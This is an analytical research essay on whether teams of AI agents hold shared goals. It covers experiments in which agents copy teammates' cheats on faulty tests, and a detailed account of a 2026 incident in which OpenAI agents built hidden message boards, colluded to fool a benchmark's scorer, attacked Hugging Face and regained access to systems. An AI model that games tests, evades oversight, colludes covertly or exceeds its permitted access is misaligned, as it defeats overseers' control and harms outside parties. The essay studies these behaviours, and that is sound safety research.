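Planting the cheat avoids this difficulty. In one experiment, Vaid raised the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to one, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. The weights and the rule were the same in both conditions, so seeing the cheat caused the increase. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models copy more may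 depend on the setting.

### Is the influence social?

Experiment 4 comes closest to answering this. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, described either as a teammate's submission or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents told it was a teammate's cheated, as did 72 of the 84 told it was their own. If the description made no difference and the agents were independent, the chance that all 12 honest agents would be in the second group is about 1 in 6,000, so mentioning a teammate probably had some effect.

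But most agents also cheated when the earlier cheat was presented as their own. If we use the 44% baseline from the experiment with planted cheats, showing an agent its own supposed cheat raised the rate by about 42 percentage points, and attributing the cheat to a teammate added another 14. On this rough calculation, about three quarters of the increase did not require a teammate. The cheat gave the agent a method that worked, and the "accepted" label suggested that the agent would get away with using it.

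The estimate could be off in either direction. The teammate group reached 100%, so a stronger social effect could not have shown up. But an agent that believes it has already cheated may keep cheating to be consistent, which would make the self-attributed cheat more persuasive than one with no author. A useful third condition would present the same accepted code with no author named.

Experiment 1 included a similar condition, in which lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet. This raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The quality of the example may matter more than its source. In Experiment 4, agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

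These results agree with Yang's finding that some models responded about as strongly to a bare number as to a neighbour's opinion. But labels can matter more in other settings. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had pairs of agents exchange answers and measured what each agent did when the two disagreed. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. When the researchers removed the labels identifying who gave each answer, the difference fell to 2 points. That model deferred to the answer because it was labelled as a peer's, whereas Vaid's agents would mostly follow the example labelled as their own.

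Vaid's agents clearly influenced one another, because changing what one agent appeared to have done changed what another did. That influence was social in the causal sense, but only slightly so in the psychological sense, since it mattered only a little that the example came from a teammate.

### Contagion in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks in which each of 256 agents saw the previous-round code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents stayed honest. No submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

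Neighbours may behave alike only because they are responding to the same problem, so this comparison is most reliable within a single problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated even though their networks also contained a planted cheater, so exposure alone was evidently not enough to cause cheating. But group size can't explain the cheating on the first problem, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in separate teams of 256 with an empty record.

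Agents can also cheat without seeing another agent do it. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The cheating agents may have worked out that honest code would not pass. Some cheating in a network could therefore be a response to other agents' failures rather than an imitation of a neighbour's cheating.

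This could all happen without the agents sharing an aim. Each agent was trying to get its own code to pass and learned how from a neighbour's cheat.

Two of Vaid's other results fit this explanation. When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. An honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. Agents that had joined a common effort to beat the tests would presumably have responded more to the cheater's encouragement.

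Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The tendency to cheat therefore mostly stayed in the conversation where it had started. A goal that belonged to the team should have been easier to pass on.

Comparing teams with lone agents can't distinguish contagion from a shared aim, because both make agents behave differently in a team. A better test would be to tell an agent that its own work has already been accepted, then give it a chance to help a teammate cheat. An agent that had only learned a useful trick would have no reason to help. An agent that shared an aim with its teammate would help, but so might one that helps anyone who asks, so the experiment would also need a teammate who asks for help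 with honest work.

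## Experiments that change the orchestrator or the members' base model

Comparing a team with a lone copy can show that teamwork changes what agents do, but it leaves the orchestrator and the base model unchanged. To find out whether either explains a team's apparent unity, an investigator has to change them.

### How often one agent decides

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, sorted 52 agent-team frameworks by how they reach decisions. They classed 23 as "dictatorial" because the final say belongs to a designated agent, such as a leader, judge or commander, or in one case to a small group. Another 13 used some form of voting, one maximised a score set from outside, and 15 had no group decision or didn't specify one.

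*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 designs for debate systems. The group decides in 52.3% of them and a judge in 39.1%. In 4.0%, a judge decides only if the group can't. Debate systems are only one kind of team, so these figures don't show that single deciders have become rarer.

The two confounds often occur together. All the debaters ran on one base model in 81.5% of the designs, and 27.8% mixed models (some designs were tested both ways). At least a fifth of the designs must therefore have combined a judge with a single base model.

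Some judges, however, read only a summary of the debate that another agent wrote, and that agent may matter more than the judge does.

### Decisive power

One way to measure a member's power is to count how often a change in that member's vote would change the team's decision. Suppose five agents vote yes or no and the majority wins. Four of them can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the fifth is decisive only when they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. The count changes if one of the five is an orchestrator:

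| Rule | Orchestrator decisive | Each other member decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five equals | no orchestrator | 6 of 16 |
| Orchestrator has the final say | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four workers vote, orchestrator breaks ties | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the last row, an orchestrator that only breaks ties has exactly as much power as a worker.

The count treats all 16 combinations as equally likely. If the agents are copies that each pick B with probability 0.9, the other four split evenly in only 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or 4.9%, of votes. Changing one copy's vote would then rarely change the result, and an observer might wrongly conclude that something above the members was making the team choose B.

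An orchestrator can also have decisive power without its own opinion affecting the decision. If it has the final say but just counts its workers' votes and announces the result, overwriting its announcement changes the decision every time. The investigator therefore has to vary the workers' reports as well as the orchestrator.

### Deciders that follow their advisers

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Ten agents on one base model ranked the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. Another agent on the same model then made the final choice after seeing either the ten real rankings or ten random ones. These are the accuracies of three models on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing scores about 25%:

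| Base model | One agent's own ranking | Decider sees real rankings | Decider sees random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.9% | 77.0% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 85.8% | 86.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 92.8% | 87.3% |

The real rankings made almost no difference to accuracy, so someone who compared only the first two columns might think that the deciders ignored their advisers. The last column suggests that GPT-3.5 mostly obeyed them. Suppose a decider adopts a random answer some fraction f of the time and otherwise answers as it would alone. For GPT-3.5,

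25f + 76.9(1 − f) = 29.9

which gives an f of about 0.91. For GPT-4, f is about 0.08. Both deciders had the final say, but one was largely a mouthpiece and the other largely made up its own mind.

The real rankings made so little difference because they came from copies of the decider, which would usually have given the same answer without them. An investigator studying a team of copies therefore has to give the orchestrator reports that its workers would not have written. Random rankings aren't ideal because they contradict one another, and GPT-4 may have detected the contradictions. Ten reports that all gave the same wrong answer would be a harder test.

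### Adding an orchestrator or messages

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, varied separately whether a team had an orchestrator and whether its workers could message one another. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team layout, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six sets of tasks that included web research, financial analysis and software repair. These are the average success rates:

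| | No messages between workers | Messages between workers |
|---|---|---|
| No orchestrator | 37.0% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 45.2% |

A single agent scored 46.6%. Compared with the isolated workers, an orchestrator added 9.3 points and messages added 10.7, but the two together added only 8.2. If the effects had added up, the team with both would have reached 57%. Either one can apparently provide most of the other's benefit, so a team's success rate is a poor guide to whether command or mutual influence unifies the team.

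The isolated teams were at a disadvantage because the program only joined their answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Orchestrated teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 50.3% worse on planning in Minecraft.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the workers' output overlapped. Isolated workers scored 0.48, workers that debated scored 0.50, and workers under an orchestrator scored 0.41, where higher means more alike. Isolated workers were thus about as alike as workers that debated, which is what the shared-model explanation predicts. The orchestrator probably made its workers less alike by giving them different jobs. The paper defines this measure in two ways, as the similarity of the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that several agents did, so the exact values mean less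 than the comparison.

The paper's best-known figures are that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in isolated teams and 4.4 times in orchestrated ones. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't show that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of all mistakes. The actual failure rates were 63.0% for isolated teams and 53.7% for orchestrated ones.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* kept the model family fixed and changed how the team made decisions. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions. Voting and a judge both worked better on logic questions, so here too a team with a single decider (the judge) resembled one without (voting).

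### Corrupting a worker or its boss

Another approach is to sabotage one agent and measure how the team's performance changes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next.

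The faulty agent in these runs was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the agent that produced the final answer, so the results don't show that hierarchies are robust in general. A judge that sees several versions of an answer can discard a bad one, which partly explains the small drop in hierarchical teams.

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared faulty workers with faulty agents that gave instructions. One system solved 25.3% of programming problems when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3% when the coding agent was. Another solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. Both differences fit the idea that agents higher up matter more, but each amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 problems. Neither system was one of the hierarchical teams, so the test did not include a faulty judge.

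Zhao and colleagues came closer to that by replacing up to ten voters with agents that answered at random. Most voting methods held up until about four voters were unreliable, while the team with a single decider collapsed first.

Whether an orchestrator contains or spreads errors may depend on where they start. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that errors quickly reached the whole team when messages passed through a hub, but built up more slowly among peers. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that orchestrated teams handle errors well, but the results are compatible if a hub filters out the errors it detects and broadcasts the rest. To test whether a goal comes from the orchestrator, investigators should therefore introduce a change there, since the orchestrator may filter out a change that starts with a worker.

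### Removing an agent or replacing its model

Removing an orchestrator can be a misleading way to test its importance. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing an agent from a team running on GPT-5.4 with switching that agent's base model to GPT-OSS-120B while keeping its role, prompt and tools. It measured each agent's importance by its Shapley value, which is the average effect on success of changing that agent, taken over all possible sets of other agents that are also changed.

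They then calculated how evenly importance was spread. A score of 1 means that all agents matter equally, and 0 means that a single agent accounts for everything. On the Minecraft planning task, the scores were:

| Team | Agents removed | Base models replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Messages between workers | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Orchestrator | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.82 |

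When the researchers removed agents from orchestrated teams, the orchestrator mattered far more than the other agents, because the team could barely function without one. When they replaced the agents' base models instead, all the agents mattered almost equally. These teams needed an orchestrator, but they didn't need a particular model in that role. If a goal disappears when someone removes the orchestrator, that may only show that the team has stopped working.

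*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that removing an agent also changes what later agents read. The paper proves that the resulting bias is at most the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the statistical distance between what later agents see with and without the removed agent. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and that distance is 0.3, the bias is at most 0.3. Replacing an agent's model can change later messages too, but later agents still receive messages from an agent in that role.

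Removing one agent at a time can also miss the contribution of agents that duplicate each other. In one of Lu and colleagues' teams, two agents had the same job, and the second added nothing once the first was there. Removing either one alone would suggest that neither mattered. Teams of copies are especially likely to have this problem.

Language models' predictions are not a reliable substitute for running the test. Lu and colleagues asked language models to predict what would happen without a given agent, and on the Minecraft task the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases. Most errors came from predicting that a team would succeed when it failed.

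Their most relevant result concerns conduct. They tested a medical team running on GPT-5-mini on diagnostic and medical ethics questions, replacing one agent's model at a time with Qwen 3.5 27B. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01. Replacing the specialist's model raised the ethics score by 0.06 and slightly lowered accuracy. When they replaced the models of three agents that seemed to be lowering the ethics score, the score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy did not fall. Removing agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

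So part of the team's apparent ethical character depended on which model filled which role. But an ethics test measures answers to set questions, and a team could score badly on it without pursuing any goal of its own.

### Teams that mix base models

Mixing base models tests the shared-model explanation more directly. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task and compared each with a team made up entirely of the stronger model. The seven mixed teams with an orchestrator did worse by 12.6 percentage points on average, while the six without one did better by 2.0 points. These pairs show what happens when the stronger and weaker models swap places:

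| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

All three pairs did slightly better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator, but the differences were 2 to 5 points and could easily be chance with about 100 questions per team. One passage in the paper puts the all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 team with an orchestrator at 32%, but a table implies 43%. The mixed Claude team scored 42%, which is either clearly better or about the same, depending on which figure is correct.

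Only one of the 13 teams combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. It scored 17%, the lowest of all, although teams made up entirely of either model scored 34% or more. Both models were evidently capable enough, so they probably worked together badly. The same problem could mislead replacement tests, because any goal will seem to disappear if the new orchestrator can't run the team.

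Other mixed teams have done better. Motger and colleagues cite a misinformation-detection system in which mixed teams beat teams of copies, but they caution that such gains may come from a more capable model rather than from the mixture. Huang and colleagues found a different hint that copies benefit from outside variety. Inserting errors into one debate system raised its score on a text-evaluation task by up to 12.1%, and they suggest that debaters on the same model had been repeating themselves until the errors interrupted them.

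None of these experiments tested whether a mixed team keeps a goal that a team of copies appeared to have. Even in such a test, the shared-model explanation would still apply in a weaker form, because different models share many errors and preferences. Suppose five agents run on a model that picks B with probability 0.9 and five on another that picks it with probability 0.8. Without any contact, all ten pick B in 0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 19%, of trials. Ten copies of the first model would do so in 35% of trials, but 19% is still about 100 times the rate at which ten fair coins all land the same way. The right baseline for a mixed team is therefore the same mixture of models working in isolation.

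A mixed team could also become less united because its new members respond less to messages, even if they share the old members' habit. Researchers could run the new models in isolation to check for the habit, and use a perturbation test to measure how easily other agents sway them.

### A replacement test in eight parts

Here is an illustration of how these changes could fit together. A team of ten workers and an orchestrator keeps recommending a product called B, although no worker's prompt mentions it. An investigator makes three changes in every possible combination:

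- **Orchestrator:** The investigator either keeps it or replaces it with one that has the same authority but different weights, new instructions and no old notes.
- **Base model:** The workers either all run on the original model, or half of them switch to other models.
- **Messages:** Workers either can or can't message one another. The orchestrator's orders and the workers' reports get through in both cases.

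The replacement models must show no preference for B when they work alone, since otherwise the switch would leave the shared habit in place. The table shows whether the team should go on recommending B if each explanation is the only one at work:

| Orchestrator | Base models | Messages | Common cause | Command | Mutual influence | System-level agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | One | On | yes | yes | yes | yes |
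| Kept | One | Off | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kept | Several | On | less often | yes | yes | yes |
| Kept | Several | Off | less often | yes | no | no |
| Replaced | One | On | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Replaced | One | Off | yes | no | no | no |
| Replaced | Several | On | less often | no | yes | yes |
| Replaced | Several | Off | less often | no | no | no |

The predictions for system-level agency assume that contact between the workers sustains the goal and that they have no other way to communicate. But they might still communicate by leaving notes in shared files or getting the orchestrator to relay messages.

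Testing all eight combinations matters because one cause can mask another. Suppose the orchestrator orders B and the shared base model also favours it. The workers will still choose B if the investigator replaces only the orchestrator, because their model favours it, or only the base models, because the orchestrator still orders it. Someone who tried each change separately could rule out both confounds and attribute the goal to the team, even though the confounds together fully explained the choice. Only the combinations that change both would reveal the mistake.

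The table also has a serious limitation, because its last two columns are identical. The replacement test can rule out a shared model and an orchestrator as sufficient explanations, but it can't distinguish a team that has a goal from agents that just copy one another. To distinguish them, the investigator could remove B from the team's usual list of products to recommend, but leave a slower way to recommend it. Agents that had only copied the choice from each other would probably settle on something else from the list, while a team that was pursuing B should take the slower way. The investigator would also need to give isolated workers the same obstacle, in case each of them pursues B independently.

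Several controls would make the results easier to trust. The investigator should sometimes replace the orchestrator with a fresh copy of itself, with its old instructions and notes, to measure how much the interruption alone disrupts the team. In other runs, the new orchestrator should inherit the old notes, which would show whether the goal was written there. (The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face lost some of their coordinating agents, which amounts to an accidental and uncontrolled version of part of this test.)

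The new orchestrator also needs accurate information about its workers. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct teams of different sub-agents, gave orchestrators three kinds of guidance drawn from experience. Removing the descriptions of what the sub-agents' models could do hurt performance most. An orchestrator that still has descriptions of the old models after a switch might assign work badly, and the team could drop B as a result.

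If the original team recommends B in 90% of runs, the test would need only about 480 runs, or about 60 of each combination, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of copies with and without messages, and with and without an orchestrator, but never replaced an orchestrator in those teams. They also tested 13 teams with mixed base models, in two of these four layouts. Lu and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for Minecraft teams of five workers and an orchestrator, which requires a result for each of the 64 possible sets of changed agents. They did this both with and without messages between workers, so their runs include all eight combinations in the table.

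But the replacement orchestrators in these experiments kept the old prompts, so a goal that came from the orchestrator's instructions would have remained after the switch. The experiments also scored only success at the assigned task. All eight rows are still empty for goals that nobody asked for. Researchers could start to fill them by giving the new orchestrator fresh instructions and counting how often the team recommends B, since Lu and colleagues' method works with any score that can be calculated from the record of a run.

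## Evidence from deployed agent groups

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the teams' goals. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent several days on a project that nobody had given them, on a system that should have kept them apart. This case is a good place to look for an aim that belongs to the group itself, but most of the agents ran on the same model and a few of them assigned much of the work, so both confounds are present.

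### What the agents did

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company intended each agent to work alone. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

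Most of the public evidence on how the agents cooperated comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

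Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw gave no way into the program. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right data without using the flaw. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject data produced that way, so they set out to get past that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

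OpenAI never set up such a check. An agent that simply submitted its answer would have passed, so the group's largest projects were unnecessary. The agents got the idea of a check from the paper that describes the benchmark and repeated it to newcomers, so even the mistake behind the whole effort had both a common cause and a way to spread.

### One model in one predicament

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest, as far as the investigators could tell, ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had ExploitGym tasks, and the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible in the way described above. So most of the agents had the same weights and type of task, and many faced the same obstacle.

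Training may also have made the agents alike in a more specific way. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the main model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", and that part of this training took place while agents were using an earlier message board, which was also unplanned. That board grew from a note an agent left in May asking for a missing file. Every copy of the model could therefore have a habit of looking for other agents and working with them.

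As a security measure, OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased the old board's messages. It restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and by the next afternoon some of the new agents were exchanging notes again. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) calls the agents persistent and reports that they "appeared to decide on their own" to work together. A common cause explains this apparent persistence more naturally than a lasting group does. The agents that rebuilt the board were new runs and the old messages were gone, but the kind of model, the kind of task and the surrounding software had stayed much the same.

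The new agents started two boards. The agent that founded what became the main board did not know that the other had appeared about five hours earlier. This resembles the matching branch names in Anthropic's game project.

Something like the reverse happened on 19 July. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. Together, the two episodes are a rough, uncontrolled version of the replacement test, and they suggest that a project can continue through either the same weights or leftover files. Neither episode isolates a group goal, because the new agents in both had their own cybersecurity tasks.

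The shared model can't fully explain the agents' apparent unity. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total. If the tasks were spread evenly, at least 6,000 agents had impossible ones, and most of those agents never took part. Nobody has published how many agents ran on each model, so the share of the main model's copies that joined is unknown. The agents that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so even before they read any messages, they were more alike than a random sample of copies would have been.

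The two models also seem to have behaved differently once they reached the board. A search for agents that had used it found 1,074 transcripts from the main model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about 29% of the Sol agents in the search (35) were attackers, compared with about 62% of the main model's agents. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have differed in their tasks, budgets or starting times. But both groups could read the same messages, so a gap this large would fit a difference in training.

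### How much one coordinator explains

The founder of the board was running out of budget when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, which took over. The newcomer divided the problem of fooling the scorer into several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, with its share falling from about 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July.

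Agents that received assignments from the coordinator often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

This is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but far less than the orchestrators in earlier sections had. Other agents sent about nine tenths of the assignments, and agents that received an assignment may not have followed it. The coordinator also did not have the final say on what anyone submitted, and it was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. The founder prompted the search for a way in, and other agents led the attack once it began.

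At first, the investigators overlooked the coordinator. Its name began with "PHASEONE", after its task, and they took this to mean a phase of one of the group's large projects, so one agent's work looked like a stage in a collective plan. They did not learn that the name referred to an agent until their third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

The agents could also restrain one another without a leader. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the idea. This is a clear case of coupling, since one message from an ordinary member stopped a plan. But asking for objections could be a mere formality. Another agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead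 when nobody answered.

Teams could sometimes carry on without a particular member. One team had agreed that only one agent, the "owner", would update a certain file. When the file vanished and the owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Continuing a project while the agent in charge is absent is one of the things people mean by acting as one, but several separate agents would be expected to do the same if each had the goal of keeping the file available and could read the same history.

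### Invented twice, then copied

The board soon became crowded, and agents began to set up mailboxes, which were folders where others could leave them messages. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used this convention. Counting them can't reveal whether the agents learned it from one another or each thought of it separately. The transcripts make it possible to trace what happened:

| When | Event | Likely explanation |
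|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 21:13 | An agent creates and announces a mailbox, but nobody uses it | First invention |
| About 5 hours later | A second agent creates one, reasoning that it might introduce a new convention | Parallel invention |
| About 5 hours after that | An agent with the same task leaves a message in the second agent's mailbox | Influence |
| About 3 hours after that | A third mailbox appears, and within minutes another agent inspects it and copies the idea | Influence |

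Both agents that invented the mailbox said they did so because the main list had grown too long. They were copies of the same model facing the same problem, so contact between them isn't needed to explain why they chose the same solution. Contact does explain the later agent's behaviour, because it said in its reasoning that the mailbox was a convention it had seen and would now use. An observer who saw only the three identical mailboxes could not have distinguished independent invention from copying.

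The parallel invention is less certain than the copying. The first agent had announced its mailbox publicly, so the second could have seen the announcement and not mentioned it. Wijk and colleagues infer from the second agent's reasoning that it came up with the idea independently, but they present this as a belief. One could test this by giving isolated copies the same crowded board without the announcement and counting how many create a mailbox.

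The founder of the board similarly misjudged its own role. Other agents had started to post after finding its messages, but its reasoning suggests that it thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and it concluded that they were a collective. Even if they had discovered it simultaneously, that would not have shown they were a collective, because unconnected copies in the same situation would do the same.

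Conventions could also spread quickly. On the morning of 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name, an agent began to sign its messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. Within about two and a quarter hours, eighteen more agents had published keys for the same purpose, at least one of them inspired by the first. The agents evidently kept track of one another as separate individuals. They could still have had a common aim, but this makes it harder to regard the board as one agent talking to itself.

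### Why the agents joined the attack

On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The second figure covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, some of which may have taken part only briefly.

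A jump from 20% to 90% is strong evidence that the post changed what the agents did, but weaker evidence that they were following one another. When all the agents read the same post, the post is a common cause of their behaviour. If each of the 533 copies that read it had a 0.9 chance of joining, regardless of what the others did, about 480 would have joined. Some agents did, however, refer to what others were doing. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to show some agents the discovery without showing them how many others had joined.

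Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
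| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Because the reasons overlap, the bottom rows are weaker evidence of command and group loyalty than they appear. Only three agents did not want information about the scorer, so at least 22 of the 25 with an assignment wanted it, as did at least 18 of the 21 that mentioned helping others. The analysts also tried to identify each agent's main motive. For about 60% it was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

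Each agent's own aim is therefore enough to explain nearly all the joining. Each believed that the scorer was keeping it from a passing grade and could expect to gain from knowing how the scorer worked. A crowd running for the same exit is unified in a similar way. This does not show that the agents were purely selfish, since information about the scorer would also have helped the others.

The investigators give more weight to cooperation in their own summary, writing that agents joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. This is hard to reconcile with a count of 21 out of 100, unless many agents had this inclination without writing it down. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent's written reasons may not be its actual reasons for joining.

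### Risking a task for the "collective"

A shared individual aim less easily explains why some agents put their own tasks at risk. Some of the board's experiments could end an agent's run or destroy its only chance of a legitimate solution. Others produced information only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so the agent could not benefit. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left.

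In one case, an agent promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to everyone else, and decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. Earlier it had reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Its decision could therefore be explained by an order, pressure from a peer, or the good of the group.

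The sacrifice was also smaller than it looks, at least as this agent saw it. It had already seen the correct data by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would fail it for that. An agent that thinks it has almost no chance of success gives up almost nothing by volunteering, so even a slight wish to help would be enough to make it volunteer. Another volunteer still had a very large budget, but it also thought it was disqualified and judged its own prospects "maybe already near zero".

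Both were probably wrong about this, because OpenAI ran no such check. Someone who knew the real scoring rules but not the agents' beliefs would think the agents had given up a near-certain pass for the group's sake, and would greatly overestimate their devotion to it.

One agent that thought it could still pass behaved differently. It had proposed one of these experiments and inspired several others to try it, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting. It had calculated that this version would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of ruining its task.

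Agents also gave help that took more effort, building tools for others' tasks that did nothing for their own. One agent considered whether a peer's success would raise its own score, then decided to help regardless. The investigators looked for agents that exploited the others' work without contributing, but noticed none. Agents rarely made explicit bargains to help only in return for help.

These agents seem to have wanted to help one another. But if training made every copy ready to help other agents, that individual habit would produce volunteers in any group that asked for them. The agents' talk of a "collective" doesn't show that they were committed to the group, since copies of one model are likely to describe their situation in similar words. Selective helping would be better evidence. An agent committed to this group should have refused requests that worked against the group's project,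 while an agent with a general habit of helping would have been more likely to grant them. Researchers could search the transcripts for such requests.

### The day the coordinators disappeared

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important organisers of the attack. All eleven leading coordinators that the AI analysts had identified were gone by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply. This looks like a test of whether the group depended on its orchestrators, since its project faded once they were gone.

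Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the leaders, so the effect of losing the leaders cannot be cleanly isolated. If 300 of 500 equally active agents stop, including all the leaders, the number of messages will fall by 60% even if the leaders had no effect on the other agents. A fairer measure would compare how much each surviving agent contributed to the attack before and after, but Wijk and colleagues do not report one. They do not know why the agents stopped, though they suspect an external process.

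The remaining agents also had their own reason to lose interest in the attack, which had so far revealed little about the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked them out. The old coordinators' messages were still on the board, so their instructions could have kept guiding the remaining agents after the coordinators stopped running.

By 13 July, the group had a new coordinator, which was organising work on a different target and had introduced signed messages. The group may have replaced its leaders in order to keep going, but it is equally possible that any copy of this model tends to start organising others when given enough budget and a board full of unfinished work. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to remove only the coordinators from one group, leave a similar group untouched, and see whether the new leaders continued the old project or introduced their own.

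### What the investigators could not test

All of this evidence is observational. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so they could not run isolated copies on the same tasks, plant or hide a message, or replace a coordinator. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. As a result, they could say least about the explanation that most needs attention, which is that every copy learned the same habit in training.

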